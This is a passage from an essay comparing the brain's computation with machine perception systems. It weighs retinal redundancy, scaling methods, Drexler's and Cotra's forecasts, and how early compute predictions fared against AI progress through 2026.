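The table's row for photographs does not show a hundredfold reduction in computation, though the way operations were counted might hide one. The network's count includes multiplications by zero, while the brain's count leaves out silent synapses. Carlsmith cites an estimate by the chip company Cerebras that 50 to 98 percent of a network's multiplications are wasted on ordinary hardware. Excluding these multiplications would improve the machine's ratio by a factor of 2 to 50.

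Researchers can measure redundancy more directly in the retina. Retinal cells of different types often respond to the same events, although there are no large pools of identical cells. Berry and Tkačik (2020), in *Clustering of Neural Activity*, estimate that at least 200 ganglion cells contribute to the signal about any one location, about seven from each of 30 types. They cite a finding that the whole population is about 11-fold redundant, but a study of a single mosaic of cells found that about 10 percent redundancy was best for carrying information.

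Noise does not seem to explain the excess. In *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2024) showed marmoset retinas photographs that moved to mimic the animal's shifts of gaze. Of the four cell types studied, parasol cells that respond to brightening had the most strongly correlated responses. More than 20 percent of the information from neighbouring cells of this type could be redundant. These cells were also the most reliable, so they had the least need for redundancy to offset noise. Midget cells that respond to dimming showed little redundancy.

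This overlap may be useful, even though an engineer might want to remove it. In *High Accuracy Decoding of Dynamical Motion from a Large Retinal Population*, Marre, Botella-Soler and colleagues (2015) located a moving bar with extreme precision using a simple weighted sum of signals from more than 100 ganglion cells. Berry and Tkačik suggest that redundant signals also help by forming clusters that later circuits can learn without a teaching signal.

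The neuroscientist Horace Barlow reached a similar conclusion about the cortex in *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001). He points out that learning requires an animal to estimate how often things happen. Ten on-off cells can represent 1,000 situations, but in his simpler model, counting each situation reliably takes about 1,000 cells. A trained classifier with fixed weights no longer has to keep such counts, so it may need fewer units because it has stopped learning rather than because its parts are reliable.

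### Jobs the machine leaves out

In several other cases, the machine also looks simpler because it does less. Sensory tissue has to adjust to changing conditions, keep learning, maintain itself and help guide a body, but the machines in the table do little or none of this while they run.

Adaptation is widespread in sensory systems. Fly photoreceptors work both at night and in daylight 1e8 times brighter, according to *Stochastic, Adaptive Sampling of Information by Microvilli in Fly Photoreceptors*. *Adaptation of the inferior temporal neurons and efficient visual processing* describes similar adjustments in V1, in motion-sensitive neurons of flies and in the auditory cortex of songbirds. Moravec's program for the retina leaves out light adaptation, which Meister's model suggests takes about 5e9 FLOP/s. Adding this would reduce the program's tenfold saving to less than twofold. The same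 amount would barely change the total for the visual cortex.

Guiding a body probably takes up more of the cortex. Carlsmith cites experiments in which the same V1 neurons in mice responded both to pictures and to the animal's own movements. In a virtual maze, identical views produced different responses depending on where the mouse seemed to think it was. In monkeys, what the animal saw explained more than 15 percent of the variation in firing for only about half of 307 V1 neurons. Some of the remaining variation was probably noise, but some may reflect other jobs. Even in the retina, Boissonnet, Tripodi and colleagues (2023) found that the firing of some output cells varied with the mouse's running speed, as reported in *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina*.

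If a tenth of the visual cortex's activity is used to label objects, the table's ratio falls from between 1 and 10 to between 0.1 and 1, and the machine has no advantage at one FLOP per spike. Carlsmith's highest guess for this share was a tenth of the visual cortex, and his lowest was 1 percent of V1. He doubted that the question has a clear answer, and compared it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

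Self-repair cannot explain the ratios, because a count of spikes leaves out the work of replacing worn-out cell parts. Lifelong learning affects the ratios more. A network with fixed weights doesn't need the computation for changing its connections, or perhaps the extra neurons that Barlow describes, but training it requires separate computation.

### Energy, space and DNA

The brain works under an energy limit and does not seem to waste computation. It keeps most neurons quiet, so it has many synapses but uses each of them rarely. Engineers with plenty of electricity often run every weight on every part of the input. The deep retina networks and the optical-flow networks perform far more operations than the tissue they are compared with.

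Engineers can build perception systems too large to fit in an animal's skull because a data centre has much more room. But the extra room doesn't reduce the number of operations a job requires.

A fly's DNA can specify its wiring in detail, but a human's cannot. If a shortage of DNA makes neural tissue wasteful, human tissue should be more wasteful than a fly's. The table fits this prediction, since machines use more computation than the fly but may use less than the human speech areas. However, the fly's circuit also has a narrower job, and the comparison with the cortex leaves out many more duties, so the pattern could come from either the difference in DNA or the difference in duties.

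Redesigning a system from scratch has simplified it where engineers could also redefine its job. A robot can correct for its camera's delay with a little arithmetic, and a speech recogniser can discard timing information it doesn't need. These shortcuts work because no later stage of processing depends on the missing signals.

### Whether the senses are already efficient

A rival explanation is that evolution left little waste for engineers to remove. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that sensory relays recode their signals to reduce redundancy while losing little information. He used the mathematical definition from information theory:

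redundancy = 1 − (information carried per second / channel's capacity per second)

A nerve that could carry 10 bits per second but carries only 6 has a redundancy of 0.4. Neighbouring points in a natural scene usually have similar brightness, so sending the brightness of every point separately would repeat a lot of information. A cell that signals the difference between a point's brightness and that of its surroundings repeats less.

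*Adaptation in auditory processing* describes one of the clearest examples, which Simon Laughlin found in blowflies in 1981. Certain cells in the fly's visual system match their responses to the contrasts that occur in nature. They use each response level equally often, which conveys the most information if a cell's range is limited and its noise is constant.

The principle also explains much about the vertebrate retina. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* reports that limiting the number of spikes predicts the division into cells that respond to brightening and cells that respond to dimming. The same limit correctly predicts that the dimming cells are often smaller and more numerous. But the theory cannot yet account for all the types of ganglion cell, and most versions assume that cells simply add up light, which is a poor approximation for natural scenes.

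Later work has also challenged the idea that the retina uses as few spikes as possible. Boissonnet and colleagues recorded from the optic tract, where the retina's output fibres run, in awake and anaesthetised mice. The typical resting rate was 20 spikes per second in awake mice and 2 under anaesthesia. Cells carried about the same amount of information per second in both states, so each spike carried less in awake mice. However, a simple weighted sum of the cells' signals recovered the stimulus better in awake mice, so a code that uses more spikes than necessary can still be easier for the receiving cells to read.

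Barlow had given up part of his original idea by 2001. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, and he put the number of neurons in V1 at about a billion. Even the lower estimate of 280 million gives 140 neurons for every fibre. The cortex cannot create information about the scene, so he concluded that redundancy must increase there. He still thought finding regularities in sensory signals was essential, but he no longer thought the brain did so to use fewer neurons.

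Efficiency also depends on which resource is scarce. Laughlin (2013), in *The influence of metabolic energy on neural computation*, argues that brains have to work with "feeble neurons" whose limited energy restricts their speed and precision. Several weak, slow pathways can then carry information using less energy than one strong pathway. Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007), in *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, measured photoreceptor energy use in four species of fly. Keeping a photoreceptor ready in the dark took about 20 percent of its maximum energy use, so a fly spends energy on capacity even when it isn't using it. Natural selection should therefore favor trimming cells that have more capacity than the animal needs.

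Neural tissue can be close to efficient in energy and wiring and still have thousands of times more synapses than a machine has parameters, because it cannot share weights or run at a billion steps per second. The evidence that it is efficient is strongest near the sense organs, where engineered replacements have not clearly used less computation for the same work. The evidence is weaker for the cortex, where it is more plausible that machines use less. But the cortex is also where machines leave out the most work, and nobody has yet measured how much of the difference would remain if they did all of it.

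## What perception implies for forecasts of other abilities

Moravec worked out how much computation a retina is worth because he wanted a figure for the whole brain. If a machine already does the job of one piece of nervous tissue, a forecaster can divide the machine's computation by that tissue's share of the brain:

brain's FLOP/s = machine's FLOP/s ÷ share of the brain that does the same job

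Carlsmith's functional method starts with the computation used by an artificial system that does the same job as part of the brain, then scales it up to estimate the whole brain. The method is attractive because it doesn't require knowing what a synapse computes. The difficulty is establishing that the artificial system and that part of the brain really do the same job.

### Scaling up the retina

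The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec multiplied his retina estimate of 1e9 instructions per second by 1e5 and got 1e14. He recalls that in the mid-1980s he scaled by the number of neurons instead and got 1e13. He switched to volume in the 1990s because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

Carlsmith applied several kinds of scaling to Moravec's program and to the two deep networks that predict ganglion cells:

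| Scaled by | Brain relative to retina | Moravec's program | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4e3–1e5 | 4e12–1e14 | 4e16–1e18 | 4e17–1e19 |
| Neurons | 1e3–1e4 | 1e12–1e13 | 1e16–1e17 | 1e17–1e18 |
| Synapses | 1e5–1e6 | 1e14–1e15 | 1e18–1e19 | 1e19–1e20 |
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 | 4e16 | 4e17 |

These estimates of the brain's compute range from 1e12 to 1e20 FLOP/s. The choice of scaling method accounts for a factor of up to 1,000, partly because sources disagree about the retina. Moravec gives its weight as 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar as 0.4 grams. The choice of machine matters even more. The deep networks are probably much larger than they need to be, and Carlsmith treated estimates based on them as only weak evidence that the brain needs more compute than his synapse count suggests. Moravec's program is too small because it omits light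 adaptation. Adding it, at 5e9 FLOP/s, would raise his estimate for the brain to 6e14 FLOP/s.

Anders Sandberg objected in 1998 that tissues with different structures and constraints can't be compared by volume, and preferred to count neurons. He also thought the retina was a biased sample because it is highly optimised and much the same throughout. Moravec replied that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one large one, so volume is a better guide to the resources used. He added that because vision matters so much to survival, the retina probably computes more per unit of volume than average tissue, which would make the 1e14 estimate too high.

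Other differences point the opposite way. The cortex has more connections and more feedback than the retina, and it learns more, which Carlsmith found especially important. Even so, several of the retina specialists he consulted were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina.

### Scaling up the visual cortex

Carlsmith also started from EfficientNet-B2, which needs 1e10 FLOP/s to label ten images per second. He assumed that the visual cortex contains 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons. He then had to guess how much of the visual cortex's capacity goes into labelling, and how much more computation a network would need to label images as well as a person.

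| Estimate | Visual cortex used for labelling | Extra computation needed | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10 times | 1e13–1e14 |
| Middle | 1% | 100 times | 1e15–1e16 |
| High | 0.3% | 1,000 times | 3e16–3e17 |

Carlsmith acknowledged that these were guesses and wrote that he had pulled the factor of 1,000 "out of thin air". EUPE-ViT-B now allows a better guess, because it probably labels ordinary photographs about as well as people do, using 35 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. Combining that factor of 35 with the middle guess for the visual cortex gives an estimate of 3.5e14 to 3.5e15 FLOP/s for the brain.

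Changing the task used for comparison can change an estimate of the compute required more than refining the estimate for a given task. EfficientDet-D7, a network that also marks where each object is, uses 3e11 FLOP per image, 300 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. Nobody knows which of the two is closer to what the visual cortex does when a person recognises a cup.

### Drexler's ratio

The engineer Eric Drexler turned the method around. Instead of estimating the brain's computation, Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, estimated how many brains a given computer is worth. His reference machine performs 1e15 FLOP/s, or one petaFLOP/s, which cost about $150,000 in 2017. For each task, he compared the fraction of that machine the program needs with the fraction of the brain's activity the same job would take:

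machine's capacity in brains = fraction of the brain ÷ fraction of the machine

He estimated that Deep Speech 2 uses about 1e9 FLOP/s, a millionth of the machine's capacity. He assumed that the relevant auditory and language areas make up 1 percent of the brain and that transcription would take a tenth of their activity, or a thousandth of the brain's capacity. Dividing a thousandth by a millionth gives 1,000, so by this estimate the machine is equivalent to 1,000 brains.

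| Task | Program's FLOP/s | Assumed share of brain | Machine's capacity in brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling images | 1e10 | 0.1% | 100 |
| Transcribing speech | 1e9 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Translating one sentence per second | 1e11 | 1% | 100 |
| Moravec's retina | 1e9 | 0.001% | 10 |

Drexler concluded that such a machine probably equals or exceeds the brain in raw capacity. He admitted that no neural tissue performs exactly the machine's task, but argued that this leaves only limited uncertainty in the comparison. For example, it would be hard to argue that the feature detection done by image networks corresponds to less than a thousandth of the brain's activity.

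In the speech example, Deep Speech 2's layers need about 7e9 FLOP/s, which lowers the ratio from 1,000 to about 140. Whisper large comes closer to human accuracy and needs 9e10 FLOP/s, which lowers the ratio to 11. But Drexler may have underestimated the share of the brain used for this task. If the speech areas take up 3 to 10 percent of the cortex, and a tenth of their activity serves transcription, the ratio rises to between 30 and 110. The range is calculated as if the cortex were the whole brain.

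Transcription would have to use about 0.3 percent or less of the speech areas' activity for the machine to be equivalent to only one brain. That share seems too low, so Drexler's conclusion holds for clear speech, although by a much smaller margin than he calculated.

It does not hold for general visual understanding. Qwen3-VL-235B would need about 4.4e14 FLOP/s to process ten images per second, and the visual areas take up a quarter of the cortex. With these figures, Drexler's formula rates his machine at about 0.6 brains. Qwen3-VL also still falls far short of human sight.

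Forecasting from solved tasks introduces a selection bias, because engineers tend to master the tasks that take little computation on the computers they have. Scaling up from those tasks assumes that the rest of the brain's work would take just as little computation to replace.

### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors is the most influential use of such figures. It tried to use them to estimate how much computation engineers would need to train a transformative AI system, meaning one that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and when someone could afford that computation.

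Cotra started from Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain and raised it about tenfold, on the assumption that engineers' designs would be somewhat less efficient. The next step was to estimate the training. A larger model takes more computation per example and usually needs more examples as well:

training compute = FLOP per second of running × seconds per example × number of examples

The number of seconds per example is hard to estimate. A system learning to predict the next word can get feedback at once, while one learning to run a company might wait months to find out whether a decision was good. Cotra therefore used short, medium and long versions. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists three further anchors, based on the computation in evolution, the computation in a human life up to age 32, and the size of the genome.

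CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the medians as about 1e32, 1e34 and 1e37 FLOP for the short, medium and long versions. It gives 1e28 for the human lifetime anchor, which Cotra weighted at 5 percent. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s for 32 years performs about 1e24 FLOP. The anchor is ten thousand times higher, mostly because Cotra allowed for machines being less efficient than people. According to Longterm Wiki, the report's median date was around 2050, and Cotra moved it to 2040 two years later.

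Evidence from perception bears on whether Cotra was right to raise the brain's computation figure tenfold. If artificial vision really needed a thousandth of an animal's computation, Cotra should have lowered the figure instead. Shor tried to check this with a comparison to bees. The corrected version puts the two sides roughly even, so it gives little reason to change the adjustment in either direction.

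Someone using the brain as an anchor in 1980 would have reached the same estimate of the computing power needed to run a system as someone using it in 2020, although programmers had learned a great deal in between. Cotra tied the estimate to the methods of 2020 and let the requirement fall in later years, but a forecaster cannot learn from the brain how good the methods of any particular year are.

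### Whether equal computation means anything

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized the approach more broadly in 2021, arguing that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can learn almost nothing about one from the other. He parodied the approach by reasoning that because the brain runs on 20 watts, human-level AI should arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

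The perception cases support the view that a skill has no single computational requirement that a forecaster could infer from the brain. Correlation detectors and the network RAFT both estimate motion, but the detectors use 7e5 FLOP/s and RAFT uses 2e13, mainly because RAFT makes finer estimates at far more points. Even at a fixed accuracy, the computation needed to label photographs has halved every year or two.

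In the fly's motion circuit and the three cortical comparisons, the tissue does between 1/200 and 90 times as much computation as the machine, counting one FLOP per spike at each cortical synapse. If biological and machine computation were unrelated, these ratios should have varied more. The range is wide, but it is useful to someone who would otherwise not know whether a skill needs 1e8 or 1e18 FLOP/s.

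The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the brain's computation sets a useful upper limit on what human-level AI would need. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives a 75 percent chance that one gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 could run an AI as inventive as the mathematician John von Neumann, after engineers had spent a few years making the AI efficient. He takes the lower part of Carlsmith's range, with 1e14 synapses and one FLOP per spike, and considers 1e14 FLOP/s a very conservative ceiling. The RTX 4090 performs 8.3e13 FLOP/s. At the time, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3e17 FLOP/s for a less demanding standard of human-level AI.

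Byrnes also argued that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of learned information, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. One of his reasons was that the visual cortex cannot share weights. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, partly because of Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised about 9,000 books almost word for word.

As a check, Byrnes compared GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter language model from 2020, to a tenth of the cortex thinking for 0.3 seconds. He found that GPT-3 did about ten times as much thinking per FLOP. But he allowed only 3e11 FLOP for both running the model and correcting its weights, and running it alone takes roughly that much. Including the correction raises the total to 1e12 FLOP and cuts GPT-3's advantage to a factor of about three.

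Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI forecasting, disagrees with Byrnes about the hardware. He believes the brain is close to the physical limits of energy efficiency, and that a graphics processor can do enough arithmetic for a brain-sized network but has perhaps a thousandth of the memory it needs. About a thousand processors could hold one such network, and they could run a thousand copies at once. A reply to Byrnes's post adds that the RTX 4090 reaches its rated speed only on dense tables of numbers, whereas brain activity is sparse.

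Current models fit Cannell's account of memory better. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K2.5 needs 500 gigabytes of memory, about as much as 20 gaming cards have, although one card could do its arithmetic. That doesn't refute Byrnes, who was describing a better algorithm that nobody has found yet.

Cannell also proposed in 2022 that a system's abilities depend mainly on the total computation used in its learning, in animals as well as machines. He estimated that a human upbringing takes about 1e25 FLOP and gave a 75 percent chance of human-level general AI by 2032. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2e25 FLOP. Cannell thought a model with that much computation would also need a suitable design and suitable training to be general, so his forecast is still open.

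### Why reasoning might be cheaper than seeing

The retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain, because other abilities may be easier to engineer than perception. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, observed that early AI programs proved theorems about as well as college freshmen, while robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. He argued that animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution has organised large parts of their brains well for these tasks. Abstract reasoning, he wrote, is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and "we're not very good at it".

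Moravec's extreme case was arithmetic. William Shanks spent several years in the nineteenth century calculating 707 digits of pi by hand and went wrong after the 527th. In 1989, a computer produced more than a billion digits. Moravec estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess and theorem proving, and a million times worse at perception and common sense.

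Bostrom argued that the rest of the brain should contain at least as much redundancy as the retina, because evolution and learning have probably optimised a basic task like edge detection more than higher thought. If so, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain overstates the computing power a machine needs to think.

Chess seems to confirm this if systems are compared by parameter count, but not if they are compared by computation. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano said that playing chess much better than a person takes a brain far smaller than an insect's. Byrnes checked the claim by comparing a chess network of fewer than 50 million parameters with a honeybee's billion synapses. Such a network applies most of its weights at all 64 squares, so evaluating one position takes roughly 3e9 to 6e9 FLOP. Shor's method yields an estimate of 1.3e10 FLOP/s for a bee's whole brain, enough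 to evaluate two to four positions per second, while strong programs of this type evaluate thousands.

### Language models and the mathematics of 2026

Language models offer a broader test, because they reason about almost anything that people write down. Kimi K2, the open model on which K2.5 builds, uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. Writing 50 tokens per second, several times faster than people talk, therefore takes:

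32e9 parameters × 2 FLOP × 50 tokens per second = 3.2e12 FLOP/s

That is about 1/300 of Carlsmith's estimate of 1e15 for the brain. If a tenth of the brain does comparable work, the model still uses only about a thirtieth as much computation as that tenth, a ratio within the range for Whisper on clear speech. Among machines, the ordering fits Moravec's argument only in part. Reasoning in text takes 35 times as much computation as transcribing speech and about nine times as much as labelling ten photographs per second. But it takes less than a hundredth of what Qwen3-VL would need to answer questions about ten images per second.

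Mathematics in 2026 went well beyond college freshmen. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. One of the largest efforts gives some idea of the cost. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had spent 88 hours solving the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Suppose each agent used 100 billion parameters per token and wrote 50 tokens per second:

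1e13 FLOP/s × 10,000 agents × 317,000 seconds ≈ 3e22 FLOP

A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s performs that much computation in a year. The assumed model size is a guess, and a model ten times larger would raise the figure to ten years. Long contexts would add more. The total also leaves out training and any ideas the agents took from people. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI used a method from his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades, though, so even a hundred brain-years of computation would support Moravec's view that people are inefficient at this kind of reasoning.

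Moravec was less successful in predicting how such machines would come about. He expected the fastest progress to come from robotics. Machines would acquire the senses and skills of animals in stages, and reasoning programs would then use the robot's model of its surroundings. Language models instead learned to reason mostly from text. Reasoning probably came first because people have written down a great deal of their reasoning but hardly anything about how their hands move when they tie a shoelace.

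### Scoring the forecasts

The early forecasters predicted hardware very well:

| Forecast | Predicted date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, mid-1980s: 1e13 operations per second for $10,000 | 2020–2030 | 2017, on a gaming card for under $1,000 |
| Bostrom, 1997: 1e14 on the best supercomputer | 2004–2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1997: 1e17 on the best supercomputer | 2015–2024 | About 2016 |
| Moravec, 1990s: 1e14 on a $1,000 computer | About 2030 | Nearly reached in 2022, on a $1,600 card |
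| Moravec, 1991: robots that clean, cook and weed, using 1e9 | 2000–2010 | No mass-produced robot does this range of work |
| Moravec, 1991: human-like reasoning joined to a robot's senses | 2030–2040 | Research mathematics by 2026, without the robot |
| Bostrom, 1997: superintelligence | By 2033 | Open |

Moravec was far too hopeful in 1974, when he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could match his low early estimate of the brain's computing power within about ten years.

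Abilities arrived years after the hardware did. A supercomputer reached Moravec's figure for the brain in 2005, but accurate transcription of varied speech took until about 2022 and research mathematics until 2026. Bostrom had expected neuroscientists to know enough about the cortex by 2004 to 2008 to supply the missing software. Engineers instead produced it through training, which needed far more computation than the forecasts allowed for. The 2005 machine could have run a thousand copies of Whisper large at full speed, but it would have needed about eight months to train the model and more than 900 years to train Kimi K2.

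Cotra did allow for training, perhaps too generously. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs of 2025 used around 5e26 FLOP, a two-hundred-thousandth of even the short version's median. Training runs in 2026 are probably larger, but they are unlikely to have closed much of that gap. The forecast of a transformative system remains open, because solving famous mathematical problems does not amount to an industrial revolution. Even so, the lifetime anchor, which Cotra gave a weight of 5 percent, looks more accurate than the anchors she favoured.

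### Running costs, training costs and breadth

Perception is a fairly good guide to what it takes to run another narrow skill. Drexler's example of translation, at 1e11 FLOP/s, lies close to Whisper's cost for transcription, and even a model that reasons in text is only about 30 times more expensive to run than an image classifier. Training costs behave quite differently:

| Skill | System | Running, FLOP/s | Training, FLOP |
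|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling ten images per second | ResNet-152 | 1e11 | 1e19 |
| Transcribing speech | Whisper large | 9e10 | 2e21 |
| Reasoning in text | Kimi K2, 50 tokens per second | 3e12 | 3e24 |

The training estimate for Kimi K2 uses its published 15.5 trillion training tokens and six FLOP per active parameter per token. From the first row to the last, the compute needed to run a system rises about 30-fold, and the compute needed to train it rises about 300,000-fold. Drexler thought that a petaFLOP/s machine could learn such tasks in hours to weeks. He was right about the systems he considered, but the same machine would need about 95 years to train Kimi K2.

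Byrnes points out that people and AI systems differ greatly in how much computation training takes relative to use. Raising an engineer to the age of 20 takes about 20 times the computation of one year's work as an adult, whereas he cites an estimate of several hundred million for the corresponding ratio in AI. No one could have inferred that difference from the computation needed to run a retina or a speech recogniser.

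Success at one skill also does not predict how much else a machine can do. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. They relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. Yet in the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a conjecture that had been open since the 1970s.
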